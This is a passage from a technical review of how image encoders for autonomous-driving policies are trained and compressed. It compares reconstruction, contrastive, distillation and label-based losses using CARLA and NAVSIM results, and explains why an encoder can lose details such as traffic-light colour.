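The encoder being trained produces $z_\theta$ from one version of the clip, and a small extra network $q_\theta$ uses it to predict $z'_\xi$, the vector of the other version. A slowly changing copy of the encoder produces $z'_\xi$, and the copy's weights are a moving average of the encoder's own. The bars mean that both vectors are scaled to length 1. The extra network is there to stop the encoder from bringing the loss to zero by giving every image the same vector, which would be useless.

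The matching loss trains the encoder to keep what two altered versions of the same input share. If the alterations shift colours, the loss favours an encoder that ignores colour, including the colour of a traffic light. Mohammed and colleagues used video variants of MoCo and BYOL that also train the encoder to give similar vectors to clips from the same video. This does little to make the encoder record things that change during a drive, such as the gap to the car in front. Both weaknesses seem to follow from the formulas, but the experiments did not test for them.

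### Copying larger vision models

Large vision models, trained on huge image collections, produce features that suit many tasks but are too slow for a car. A small encoder can learn to reproduce those features, a form of distillation. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConDenseDrive*, trained an encoder with 22 million weights to copy three frozen teachers: DINOv3 for visual structure, SigLIP2 for meaning and Depth Anything 3 for geometry. For each teacher $m$, the loss has two parts:

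$$\ell_m = a\,C\big(A_m(F),\,T_m\big) + b\,H\big(A_m(F),\,T_m\big)$$

$F$ is the small encoder's features for the patches of an image, and $T_m$ is teacher $m$'s features after rescaling. A small adapter $A_m$, used only during training, converts $F$ to the format of $T_m$. The loss $\ell_m$ combines $C$, which compares the direction of the features, and $H$, which compares their individual values, with weights $a$ and $b$. Training lowers the average of $\ell_m$ over the three teachers. The loss covers all patches, so the encoder learns to match the teachers' features for the sky as well as for a cyclist.

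They tested the encoder on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving. The system plans a path for each scene, and the benchmark scores the plan without letting other road users react to it. The score, PDMS, runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \cdot \text{DAC} \cdot \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. The other terms measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). Because NC and DAC multiply the rest, a serious crash reduces the score for that scene to zero. Human drivers score 94.8.

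With a standard pretrained encoder of the same size, Li and colleagues' system scored 91.8. Training the encoder to copy the three teachers raised the score to 94.1. The planner was trained by imitation, learning to reproduce human paths and to predict how the benchmark would score each candidate path. The distilled encoder also kept adapting to driving through small added weights, so the gain may differ for an encoder that stays fixed. Li and colleagues note that DriveZero also trains its encoder to learn from several teachers, and adds reinforcement learning to train its planner.

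*ReDrive* (2026) reports smaller gains from extra training on driving video, again for imitation learning on NAVSIM. Its encoder started from V-JEPA2, a large pretrained video model. Further training on four-frame driving clips raised the score from 88.9 to 89.2, and learning to predict future features along with the planner raised it to 89.9. Keeping the encoder frozen lowered the score to 85.7, a larger change than either gain.

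### Five encoders on one steering task

Mohammed and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of these training goals for reinforcement learning. They trained four encoders on BDD100K, a large collection of real driving video, without using its labels. One was a VAE, and the others used MoCo, BYOL and dense predictive coding (DPC), which predicts the features of future frames and trains with a contrastive loss. All four were 3D-ResNet18s, whose filters slide across time as well as across the image, and took four colour frames of 128×128 pixels. A fifth encoder came from YOLOPv2, a network trained on BDD100K's labels to detect objects, drivable areas and lane lines.

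Mohammed and colleagues froze each encoder and used its features in CARLA without further training on simulated images. They trained the policy with PPO, an actor-critic method. The car had to follow its lane and avoid collisions, but the policy only steered, while CARLA's autopilot controlled the acceleration. They limited the policy to steering because speed control would have needed further inputs, such as speed limits, and made it harder to compare the encoders.

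The reward was deliberately simple:

$$r = -2\,r_l - 30\,r_c$$

Here $r_l$ is 1 when the car leaves its lane and $r_c$ is 1 when it collides. Both are otherwise 0, so a perfect episode scores 0. An episode lasted 400 steps unless the car crashed. The reported result for each setting is the median of three runs.

| Encoder | How it learned | Result with a frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOPv2 | Labels for objects, drivable area and lanes | Zero penalty after about 500 episodes |
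| BYOL | Matching two versions of a clip | Zero penalty after about 700 episodes |
| MoCo | Matching, and separating different clips | Zero penalty after about 850 episodes |
| VAE | Rebuilding the frames | Better than DPC, weaker than the matching methods |
| DPC | Predicting future features | Still leaving its lane after 1,800 episodes |

The paper concludes that reconstruction produced weaker features than matching, although its wording leaves unclear whether the VAE's policy ever reached zero penalty. It suggests that contrastive learning may do harm because it pushes apart similar videos. That could explain why MoCo did slightly worse than BYOL, but MoCo and DPC use the same kind of loss and only DPC failed. With three runs for each setting, a gap of 150 episodes is weak evidence.

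YOLOPv2's lead cannot be attributed to labels alone, because its network is also larger and has a different architecture. It is more surprising that BYOL came so close without any labels.

Training the whole network from reward, with a similar architecture and the same settings, stalled at a reward near −4 per episode. The penalty for a collision is 30, so a policy averaging −4 cannot have crashed often, and its average is consistent with about two lane departures per episode. The comparison favours the frozen encoder on speed of learning but is weaker evidence about final performance, because even 1,800 episodes amount to at most 720,000 steps, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues considered 10 million few for learning from pixels.

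A simpler task produced a different ranking. *Decoupling State Representation Methods from Reinforcement Learning in Car Racing* (Montoya, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2021) used PPO to train policies for a top-down racing game, with encoders that compressed four 96×96-pixel grayscale frames into 64 numbers. Over six runs, the policy trained directly on pixels averaged 895 points and the one with a frozen VAE averaged 704. The policy with a frozen contrastive encoder averaged 355, and its runs ranged from 40 to 646. A policy with a random, untrained encoder scored 4.

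The VAE reached that score only after Montoya and colleagues spaced its four input frames at the same interval as the policy's. An ordinary VAE scored about 150 points. The contrastive method also improved when its loss included the car's actions, so that the encoder had to match each image with the action taken. In this game the track fills much of the picture, so a per-pixel loss already favours what matters for driving. Real street video has far more irrelevant detail, which may be why reconstruction did worse for Mohammed and colleagues.

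### How compact should the vector be?

Mohammed and colleagues also varied which of the encoder's outputs the policy received. The first version used 2,048 numbers from the projection layer, which is near the end of the encoder and serves the matching task. The second used 2,048 numbers from the last convolutional layer, averaged over time and over all positions in the image. The third used the same layer averaged over time only, which left a 4×4 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, or 32,768 in all. They trained a smaller and a larger policy network for each version.

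The projection-layer vector did poorly with every type of encoder tested. The averaged vector gave mediocre to good results depending on the encoder, and the grid gave the best. The projection-layer and averaged vectors were the same length, so length alone does not explain the difference between them. The projection layer had adapted closely to the matching task and may have discarded details that the policy needed. Averaging removes information about position, such as which side of the frame a lane marking is on, whereas the grid retains it.

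The grid makes the policy network much larger. The policy's first two layers, which read the grid, have about 10 million weights, all trained from reward, while the whole control network of Khan and colleagues has about 13,400. Mohammed and colleagues concluded that the design of the layers reading the grid matters less when the encoder is good. The DPC encoder needed the larger network to do well.

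The systems described so far, and one that comes next, differ widely in how many numbers the policy or planner receives:

| System | How the driver learned | Values in the input | Numbers passed on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargar and Kyrki | Reinforcement learning | 45,056 (view from above) | 20 | 2,253× |
| Khan and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 49,152 | 64 | 768× |
| Montoya and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 36,864 (view from above) | 64 | 576× |
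| Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka | Reinforcement learning | 12,288 (view from above) | 64 | 192× |
| Mohammed and colleagues, vectors | Reinforcement learning | 196,608 | 2,048 | 96× |
| Mohammed and colleagues, grid | Reinforcement learning | 196,608 | 32,768 | 6× |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 995,328 | 8,192 | 122× |
| DrivoR | Imitation and learned scoring | about 9.3 million | 24,576 | 377× |
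| Li and colleagues | Imitation and learned scoring | 18.3 million | 49,152 | 373× |

The shortest vectors mostly come from top-down images from which a simulator has already removed weather, shadows and buildings. Among the longest is the "compact" representation of Li and colleagues, which covers four cameras at two moments and contains exactly as many numbers as one whole camera frame in Khan's system.

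Kargar and Kyrki tried several lengths for their VAE's vector. Short vectors forced the network to mix several properties of the scene in one entry. Longer vectors left most entries unused, as expected from the second term of the VAE loss. They chose 20 entries, though a few were still nearly constant.

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of compression with large encoders. Its model, DrivoR, learns to imitate human paths and to score candidate paths. The encoder is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. Kirby and colleagues added 16 extra tokens per camera, called registers, which collect information from the patches as the image passes through the network. The planner receives only the registers.

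In DrivoR, the encoder's initial training affected the score far more than the number of tokens passed to the planner. On NAVSIM's validation scenes, DrivoR scored 90.0 with 64 registers for four cameras, 89.7 with 20 registers, and 90.2 when the planner received all 16,000 or so patch tokens. The score was 70.1 when the encoder started from random weights, 87.5 when it started from training on labelled photographs, and 90.0 when it started from DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels.

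These results apply to an encoder that adapts to driving during training. When Kirby and colleagues froze the encoder, the score was 84.4 if they trained only the registers and 88.2 if the planner received every patch token. Compression therefore lowered the score by 3.8 points with a frozen encoder, compared with 0.2 points with an adapting one. *FROST-Drive* provides similar evidence. It progressively shortened the output of a frozen encoder before passing it to an imitation-trained planner, and concluded that the richness of the features was a key driver of performance.

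Together with the grid result of Mohammed and colleagues, this suggests that a short vector is risky when the encoder was trained for another purpose and then frozen. A vector of a few dozen numbers can be enough when the training goal resembles driving or the input is simplified. For a frozen encoder trained on general video, a larger grid of features is safer, though it needs more memory and a larger policy network. Of these three results, only Mohammed's comes from reinforcement learning.

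Other recent designs also pass on a small set of tokens. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that compresses thousands of image tokens from all cameras and time steps together, rather than one image at a time. *NTR* (2026) makes the compact tokens more informative by also training the network to reconstruct a teacher model's hidden features from those tokens alone. In one version of *Argus* (2026), the policy is first trained by reinforcement learning without cameras, and an image encoder then learns to produce the 896 values that the policy takes as input.

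### Removing content instead of numbers

Training can also remove irrelevant detail from an encoder's output vector without shortening it. Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, used perception networks as teachers to do this. They added their method to six existing planners, all trained by imitation, and removed the teachers after training.

The first technique uses segmentation. A small network expands each patch token $x_i$ into a longer list of channels $z_i$ (from 384 numbers to 1,536 in DrivoR), and a learned gate $g$ opens or closes each channel. The system then subtracts the contribution of the closed channels:

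$$x_i' = x_i - W_{\text{dec}}\left[(1 - g) \odot z_i\right]$$

$W_{\text{dec}}$ converts the channels back to the token's format, and $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. A segmentation network labels each patch in advance. One loss closes channels that are more active on sky, vegetation and buildings than on roads and vehicles, and another keeps driving-related classes recognisable in what remains. Training aims to leave about 60% of the channels open.

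The second technique uses object detection. A separate network summarises each training scene's detected objects, planned route and future path in 32 numbers. For any scene $a$ and two others, $p$ and $q$, where $p$ is more like $a$ according to these summaries, the loss is

$$\left[D_{ap} - D_{aq} + 0.4\,(S_{ap} - S_{aq})\right]_+$$

$S$ is the similarity of two summaries, and $D$ is the distance between the encoder's own compact vectors. The bracket with a plus sign replaces negative values with zero. If $p$ has a similarity of 0.9 to $a$ and $q$ has 0.4, the loss is zero once $p$ is at least 0.2 closer to $a$ than $q$ is. Two streets that look different but require the same manoeuvre therefore end up with similar vectors.

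Zhang and colleagues tested the method mainly on the second version of NAVSIM. This version adds rendered views from positions the recorded car never occupied, which test whether a planner can recover from a bad position. Its extended score also covers traffic lights and lane keeping. With a single front camera, DrivoR's score rose from 46.3 to 46.7 with segmentation, to 47.7 with detection, and to 47.3 with both. Segmentation raised the scores of all six planners by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Detection alone lowered the scores of the four planners whose encoders had no register tokens.

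These are small gains on a noisy benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report that scores vary by about one point between runs, and they averaged three to five runs to reduce this variation. The detection result also depended on the teacher's input. Of the four versions they tried, only the one that left out the road layout beat the ordinary DrivoR, and they compared the versions on the same test scenes used for the headline figure. Among the 2,081 scenes where DrivoR had trouble with or without the method, the combined method was clearly better in 306 and clearly worse in 228.

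When Zhang and colleagues faded out the image patches showing sky, vegetation and buildings before DrivoR's encoder, the score fell from 46.3 to 42.9. When they did so near the end of the encoder, it fell only to 45.1. They suggest that the early layers need the whole image for context, and that by the later layers each patch already contains information from its neighbours. Li and colleagues merged patches partway through their encoder, which doubled the speed and slightly raised their score on the first version of NAVSIM, from 94.3 to 94.5. They chose the patches by how much attention each received from the planner's register tokens, which training on driving had shaped, whereas Zhang and colleagues used a fixed list of classes.

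## What is lost when the encoder does not know what driving requires?

A reconstruction loss penalizes errors according to how much they change the rebuilt image, but in driving, errors matter according to how much they change what the car should do. Researchers call this gap objective mismatch. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studied it in world models, which are trained to predict what happens next but used to choose actions. Murphy describes the same problem in models that predict images, which may learn the background at the expense of small moving objects.

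### A traffic light in the reconstruction loss

Suppose an autoencoder compresses and rebuilds 288×288 colour frames, and a distant traffic light covers 4×4 pixels. The light takes up 16 of 82,944 pixels, about 0.02% of the image. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and the rebuilt frames have an average squared error of 0.01 per colour value, so a typical value is off by about 0.1. The total loss over the 248,832 colour values in each frame is about 2,488.

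Now suppose the decoder reconstructs the red light as green. Pure red is (1, 0, 0) and pure green is (0, 1, 0), so each pixel adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the loss, and the 16 pixels add 32, about 1% of the total. Raising the average error across the whole frame from 0.0100 to 0.0101 would increase the loss by the same amount, and nobody would notice the difference in the image.

If the latent vector does not record the light's colour, the decoder minimises the penalty by outputting the average of the colours it has seen. If lights are green a quarter of the time, that average is (0.75, 0.25, 0), and the expected error is 0.375 per pixel, or 6 for the whole light. Recording the colour would therefore reduce the error by only 6 out of 2,488. A 1% reduction in error across a third of the image would remove about 8, so an encoder with room for one more detail reduces the error more by refining the sky.

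An encoder with capacity to spare would record the colour, because doing so still reduces the reconstruction error by 6. In a β-VAE, however, a large enough β makes the penalty for recording the colour greater than that reduction, and the encoder then minimises its loss by leaving the colour out.

Toromanoff and colleagues made this argument without doing the arithmetic or training an autoencoder to test it. Kendall's VAE had helped a real car follow a lane, but they argued that an autoencoder would fail on traffic lights, where the few red or green pixels matter most for driving.

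### Why more policy training cannot bring the colour back

If the encoder maps a frame with a red light and a frame with a green light to the same vector, the policy's action probabilities are the same for both frames, whatever its weights are.

Take a car at a light that is green 25% of the time. Going on green earns +1, running a red earns −5, and stopping earns 0. A policy that cannot tell the colours apart can only choose a probability $p$ of going, and its average reward is

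$$p\,\big(0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times (-5)\big) = -3.5\,p$$

A policy that cannot see the traffic light's colour gets an average reward of −3.5 if it always goes. Its best choice is never to move ($p = 0$), which gives 0. A policy that sees the colour goes on green, stops on red and averages 0.25. More training only brings the blind policy closer to standing still.

The same defect can also produce the opposite behaviour. If the light is green a fraction $g$ of the time, always going earns $6g - 5$, which is positive once $g$ exceeds 5/6, so the blind policy drives through every light, including red ones. Either way, the behaviour looks like a fault in the reward or the policy, although the encoder caused it.

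A vector that distinguishes the colours most of the time may not help either. Suppose a policy could read the colour correctly from the vector 90% of the time. It would read "green" correctly in 22.5% of all cases and wrongly in 7.5%, so going whenever it reads "green" would earn 0.225 − 0.375 = −0.15 on average, which is worse than stopping. Under this reward, the reading has to be right about 94% of the time before it helps.

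Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, turned the requirement into a definition. An encoder $\phi$ is sufficient for the best policy $\pi^*$ if, for any two states,

$$\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi^*(s_1) = \pi^*(s_2)$$

An encoder can discard a lot of information, but it should give two states the same vector only if the best policy takes the same action in both. For example, a wet street and a dry one can share a vector if the car should drive the same way on both, but a red light and a green light need different vectors.

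Rakelly and colleagues also use a stricter condition, which requires states that share a vector to have the same true value $Q^*(s,a)$ for every action $a$. The looser condition guarantees that a policy using the vector could drive as well as possible, but only the stricter one guarantees that Q-learning will find that policy.

### Training goals that can drop the light by design

Training goals that don't involve reconstructing pixels can also lead an encoder to lose a traffic light. Rakelly and colleagues analysed three such goals, assuming unlimited computing precision and data that cover every state. A goal that fails under these ideal conditions has no guarantee of working under realistic ones.

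The inverse goal trains the encoder so that the agent's action can be predicted from the vectors before and after a step. This training rewards the encoder only for keeping information about what the agent controls. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a stoplight. The car does not control the light's colour, so the vector may omit it and the policy may drive through a red light.

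The state-only goal trains the encoder so that the current vector predicts a later one, without being told the action. Rakelly and colleagues consider the frame-matching method that Stooke and colleagues used in the laser-tag game closely related. An encoder trained with the state-only goal can lose things that depend entirely on the agent's next action, because nothing in the current state predicts them. In Rakelly and colleagues' driving example, if the vector does not show whether the headlights are on, the policy cannot learn to use them in rain and switch them off in sunshine.

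The forward goal is also to predict the next vector, but from the current vector and the action together. Rakelly and colleagues proved that an encoder that fully achieves this goal is sufficient for any reward. But the encoder must keep everything predictable in the scene, whether or not it matters for driving.

They then tested the theory in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and trained an actor-critic agent on its output. With the inverse goal, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. A separate network made large errors when estimating the fruit's position from the vector, as the theory predicts, because the agent does not control the fruit.

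In another version of the game, the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch anything. The state-only encoder's vector was no better than chance at predicting whether the gripper was open, so the best the agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. In both games, the forward goal worked at least as well as learning from reward alone. When Rakelly and colleagues put randomly coloured circles in the background, the gap between sufficient and insufficient goals widened.

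Rakelly and colleagues proved that also training the encoder to predict the immediate reward is not enough to repair the inverse goal. In the traffic-light example, a car approaching the light gets no reward on that step whether the light is red or green, so predicting the immediate reward does not train the encoder to distinguish the two colours until the car is crossing.

These results concern what an encoder can discard while still meeting its training objective, but it may keep more than the objective requires. Rakelly and colleagues note that an insufficient objective can work well in simulated benchmarks. They also conjecture that a VAE with perfect reconstructions would be sufficient, while one with imperfect reconstructions might not be. Any VAE that compresses a street scene to a few dozen numbers will reconstruct it imperfectly.

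### Training the encoder on what driving needs

The most direct remedy is to include what driving requires in the encoder's loss. *CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge* (Toromanoff, 2019), a poster about the entry to the 2019 challenge, listed the traffic light as the "major issue" in applying reinforcement learning to the task. Toromanoff and colleagues designed their full system largely around this issue.

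The encoder is a modified ResNet-18 that takes four input frames stacked into 12 channels. Where the standard network halves the grid with 1×1 filters that move two positions at a time, skipping three quarters of the input, this encoder uses 2×2 filters. A new layer replaces the final pooling and classification layers and outputs the 8,192 numbers of the latent vector as a 4×4 grid with 512 channels.

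During the encoder's training, small extra networks used these numbers to predict several things that CARLA knows exactly:

- a semantic segmentation with six classes: moving obstacles, traffic lights, road markings, road, pavement and background
- the state of the traffic light, as a choice between two classes
- the distance to the light
- whether the car is at an intersection
- the car's distance from the middle of the lane and its angle to the road

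The traffic-light part of the loss had a weight of 10, and every other part had a weight of 1. If the network gave a red light only a 0.1 probability of being red, a cross-entropy loss would be 2.3, or 23 after weighting, whether the light covered 16 pixels or 1,600.

The training data were about a million frames, recorded mainly in two CARLA towns while the simulator's autopilot drove. The camera was moved around the car so that some views were off-centre. The policy receives the frozen encoder's vector instead of the predictions. Toromanoff and colleagues call this "implicit affordances", because the vector contains information about the traffic light and the lane but no entry is labelled with it.

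As in Khan and colleagues' work, the decoder had no side connections to the encoder's early layers. In a single run with side connections, the car crossed 58.6% of intersections, compared with 64.4% without them.

The policy learns by Rainbow-IQN Ape-X, a form of Q-learning. Rainbow combines six improvements to deep Q-learning. IQN (implicit quantile networks) estimates the distribution of an action's possible returns instead of only the average. Ape-X runs several copies of the simulator at once and collects their experience in one replay buffer, which was necessary because a single copy of CARLA was too slow.

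The policy network combines the vector with recent speeds and steering angles, then branches into six heads, one for each navigation command: follow the lane, turn left, turn right, go straight, change lane left or change lane right. Each head scores 36 or 108 actions, which pair 9 or 27 steering values with three throttle levels and one brake level. To reduce swerving, Toromanoff and colleagues averaged the predictions of three successive snapshots of the network.

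The reward has three parts. The speed part is 1 when the car travels at the desired speed and falls linearly to 0 as its speed moves away from that value. The desired speed is normally 40 km/h but drops towards zero as the car nears a red light or an obstacle. The position part falls from 0 in the middle of the lane to −1 at two metres from it, and the third part penalises the car for pointing away from the direction of the road. An episode ends with a reward of −1 if the car hits something, runs a red light, leaves its lane or stands still for no reason.

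### Removing one loss at a time

Toromanoff and colleagues tested what each part of the encoder's training contributed by removing it and training a new policy. They used Town05, a large CARLA town with American traffic lights, which hang on the far side of the junction and look small from the stop line. They drove ten routes, each with ten intersections, ten times in varying weather, among 50 vehicles, with a pedestrian crossing ahead of the car every 20 to 30 seconds. Training took 20 million steps, about 20 days of simulated driving.

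| How the encoder was trained | Intersections crossed | Lights passed without an infraction | Pedestrians passed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses, then frozen | 61.9% | 97.6% | 76% |
| Without segmentation, then frozen | 41.6% | 96.5% | 63% |
| Without the traffic-light state, then frozen | 33.4% | 80% | 82% |
| Random weights, frozen | 0% | not applicable | not applicable |
| By the driving reward only | under 10% | not given | not given |

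As expected, the car ran more red lights without the traffic-light loss and hit more pedestrians without segmentation, the only loss that covered pedestrians and vehicles. The 82% in the last column is only an apparent exception, because a car that does not move cannot hit pedestrians. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore treat the share of intersections crossed as the main measure.

The car without the traffic-light loss still passed 80% of lights correctly. Toromanoff and colleagues estimate that guessing would score 25%, because the lights are green a quarter of the time. They suspect that some information about the colour survived because the segmentation has a class for traffic lights, though not for their state. The experiment also does not rule out that vehicles waiting at the junction revealed the colour. The mismatched loss weakened the information about the light without erasing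 it, but the share of intersections crossed still fell by almost half.

Reinforcement learning results vary a lot between runs, so a single table is weak evidence. In the paper's *Supplementary materials* (2020), Toromanoff and colleagues report repeating three of the experiments. After 20 million steps, the encoder trained with all losses averaged 64.4% over two runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The version without segmentation averaged 41.7% over two runs, and the version without the traffic-light state averaged 27% over five, with a standard deviation of 5.7. These gaps are much larger than the variation between runs.

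After 10 million steps, halfway through training, the averages were 24.9% with all losses, 27.7% without segmentation and 17.9% without the traffic-light state, each with a standard deviation of seven to nine points. The benefit of segmentation was not yet visible. One possible explanation is that every policy first has to learn to steer and keep moving, and the missing information limits it only afterwards.

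The same figures change how to read the last row of the table. Toromanoff and colleagues trained three networks from reward alone: the small network used for Atari games with 84×84 images, a version of it enlarged for 288×288 colour images, and the full ResNet-18. On average, each crossed fewer than one intersection in ten. They stopped these runs at 10 million steps because the larger networks trained slowly, so the results should be compared with the 24.9% that their own system had reached by then, not with 61.9%. Training the encoder on labels was still clearly better, but it is unknown whether the reward-trained networks would have improved with more time.

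### When the vector is adequate and the car still runs the light

A good vector does not guarantee good driving. Toromanoff and colleagues took a slightly better-trained version of their encoder, with which the car crossed about 75% of intersections and passed 98% of lights correctly. They then changed only the reward, fixing the desired speed so that it no longer dropped near red lights and obstacles. The −1 at the end of an episode was now the only signal from which the policy could learn to brake. With this reward, the car crossed 50.3% of intersections, passed 31% of lights correctly and avoided 42% of the pedestrians. The encoder had not changed, so the vector still contained the information about the lights, but the policy had not learned to use it from the new reward.

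The two causes are hard to tell apart from the driving alone, as a later system shows. In *From Imitation to Exploration*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained RAMBLE to drive in CARLA. Its encoder compresses four camera views and a laser scan into a vector, which a decoder turns into a labelled overhead map. On the routes of CARLA's first public leaderboard, RAMBLE completed 98.2% of the distance, more than any of the imitation-trained systems it was compared with. But it ran 1.76 red lights per kilometre, against 0.05 for TransFuser++, one of those systems. Its infractions helped pull its driving score down to 39.4 out of 100, against 70.9 for TransFuser++.

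Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute RAMBLE's red-light violations to the reward, which had no specific penalty for them, and say they lacked the staff to write such rules. This explanation is plausible, and the constant-speed experiment by Toromanoff and colleagues supports it. But Li, Jiang and colleagues do not report whether the light's colour could be read from RAMBLE's vector, so the encoder may also have lost this information.

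RAMBLE's encoder also illustrates that labels alone do not remove the problem of small objects, because an ordinary segmentation loss still adds up over pixels. Khan and colleagues dealt with this by giving rare classes more weight. RAMBLE uses the focal loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,(1 - P)^{\gamma} \log P$$

where $P$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct label, $\alpha$ balances the classes, and $\gamma$ here is a focusing parameter, unrelated to the discount factor. With $\gamma = 2$, a pixel with $P = 0.1$ counts about 1,800 times as much as one with $P = 0.9$. Under ordinary cross-entropy it counts 22 times as much. Large areas of road that the decoder already labels correctly therefore stop dominating the training, whichever class the difficult pixels belong to.

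### Labels cover what their designers foresaw

Every remedy of this kind requires someone to know in advance what matters for driving. Toromanoff's six classes include no separate class for a stop sign, a fallen ladder or a parked car's opening door. Unless these details affect one of the other losses, training does no more to make the encoder preserve them than a reconstruction loss did to make it preserve the colour of a traffic light.

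*TaskSense* (2026) keeps reconstruction as the main training signal for a world model but rebuilds only the parts of the image that are relevant to the task. The encoder no longer has to record the sky, but the difficulty is now in deciding which parts are relevant. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024), which trains agents on images with distracting content, describes how the encoder can learn to drop a relevant object if the reconstruction target leaves it out.

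One remedy is to train two decoders. One rebuilds the image with the irrelevant parts masked out, and the other predicts the mask. Training ignores the reconstruction error at any pixel that the supplied mask marks as irrelevant but the predicted mask marks as relevant. This made training more robust to noisy masks and improved the agents' performance. It should help when a segmentation tool misses a cyclist in one frame in ten, but it can hardly help if the masks never include cyclists, because the mask predictor learns from those masks.

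*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* tried a remedy with a similar difficulty. It weighted each training example by how close it was to the best course of action, from 1 on that course to 0 at the edge of the data. The agent then needed fewer samples to learn a standard task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. But the weights came from expert demonstrations, so someone already had to know how to do the task well.

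Robot experiments suggest that encoding even one object separately can help a great deal. *ROLL* (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target. An earlier method, Skew-Fit, often moved the arm to its target position and ignored the puck, which is a reasonable way to match a target image in which the arm is much larger than the puck. *ROLL* added a VAE for the object alone, and the policy then aligned the puck every time. Replacing that VAE with one for the whole scene made the results worse.

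The nearest comparison in driving is *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (Agarwal, Arora and Schneider, 2021), which trained three versions of a policy in CARLA with PPO. The first received the distance and speed of any vehicle up to 15 metres ahead, taken directly from the simulator. The second received a vector from an autoencoder that compressed segmented views from above, and had to detect the vehicle ahead from that vector. The third received both.

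With the explicit numbers, the policy learned the task within 6 million steps, while the two versions with the autoencoder needed about 12 million. In dense traffic in a town not used for training, the car completed 91% of its routes with the explicit numbers, 79% with the autoencoder and 89% with both. The difference is modest, probably because the segmented view had already removed most of the irrelevant detail that an autoencoder might encode. The autoencoder was still training while the policy learned, so its changing output could explain some of the slower learning.

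Agarwal and colleagues gave all three versions the traffic light's state and distance directly from the simulator, so the comparison doesn't test whether the autoencoder preserves traffic lights, the detail that a reconstruction loss is most likely to lose. Their tests also had no pedestrians.

A short list of hand-picked labels can still work well. Toromanoff and colleagues won the camera-only track of the CARLA challenge with one. On the hardest task of the 2017 CARLA benchmark, their car succeeded in 100% of episodes, compared with 7% for the original reinforcement learning baseline. That benchmark is lenient, though. Agarwal and colleagues point out that an episode counts as a success even if the car collides with something on the way. On the stricter NoCrash benchmark, in dense traffic in the training town, Toromanoff's car succeeded in 70% of episodes, about the same as the 71% for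 Learning by Cheating, a strong imitation-learning system.

CARLA's tests mostly contain lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, and the encoder's losses covered exactly those things. Success there shows that the designers foresaw the contents of the simulator, which is much easier than foreseeing the contents of a real road. Winning a CARLA challenge at the time also didn't require driving well. According to CARLA's *Previous Challenges*, the winner of the 2020 sensor track scored 24.98 out of 100, completed 47% of its route distance, and hit other vehicles 2.33 times per kilometre.

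## What does a single frame's vector leave out?

The traffic light in the previous section was in the camera image, and the encoder lost it. Other things that driving depends on are not in the image at all. Take two identical frames with a stopped van 25 metres ahead, one captured at 10 m/s and the other at 20 m/s. A car that brakes at $a$ = 5 m/s² from speed $v$ stops within

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

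which is 10 metres from 10 m/s and 40 metres from 20 m/s. The slower car can travel another 15 metres, or a second and a half, before it has to brake. The faster car will hit the van at about 12 m/s even if it brakes at once. An encoder that works on one frame gives both situations the same vector, so the policy cannot respond to them differently.

Researchers call this partial observability, meaning that the policy's observation does not determine the state on which the best action depends. If two states that need different actions produce the same image, no training loss can make a single-frame encoder sufficient in Rakelly and colleagues' sense.

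### Measured speed, stacked frames and memory

The simplest remedy is to append the car's measured speed to the vector, which distinguishes the two situations with the van. Kendall's and Toromanoff's policies both received it. But the car's own speed doesn't show how anything else is moving. A car 30 metres ahead looks the same in one frame whether it is parked or driving away.

Stacking several recent frames adds information about motion, but the differences between frames can be tiny. Suppose a camera with a 90-degree field of view produces images 128 pixels wide. A car 1.8 metres wide then spans 3.84 pixels at 30 metres. If the gap closes at 10 m/s, the car spans 3.97 pixels a tenth of a second later and 4.61 pixels after half a second. A reconstruction loss barely changes if the encoder misses a difference of an eighth of a pixel, so frames taken close together may give the policy very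 little information about motion. The fading trails of some vehicles nearly vanished from Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's reconstructions, probably for the same reason.

A stack also covers only a short time. Four frames at ten per second span 0.3 seconds. If a cyclist has been behind a parked van for two seconds, none of the four frames shows the cyclist.

The third remedy is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory vector $h$ and updates it at every step from the latent vector $z$ and the action $a$:

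$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, z_t, a_t)$$

The policy then receives both $z_t$ and $h_t$. In principle $h_t$ can hold information from any earlier moment, with the same amount of computation per step however long the drive, but in practice it holds the information that helps reduce its training loss. Designers therefore have to choose a training goal for the memory as well as for the encoder.

### A controller with 867 weights

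In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained the memory to predict the next latent vector, so that it served as a world model. They tested it on a top-down car-racing game with randomly generated tracks. The player steers, accelerates and brakes, and scores higher by covering more of the track in less time. The game counts as solved at an average of 900 points over 100 consecutive attempts.

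They built the system in four steps:

1. A random policy played 10,000 episodes while the system recorded the frames and actions.
2. A VAE with 4.3 million weights learned to compress each 64×64 colour frame into 32 numbers.
3. A recurrent network with a memory of 256 numbers, and about 422,000 weights, learned to predict the next vector. It outputs a probability distribution, a mixture of five bell curves, because the same situation can continue in several ways.
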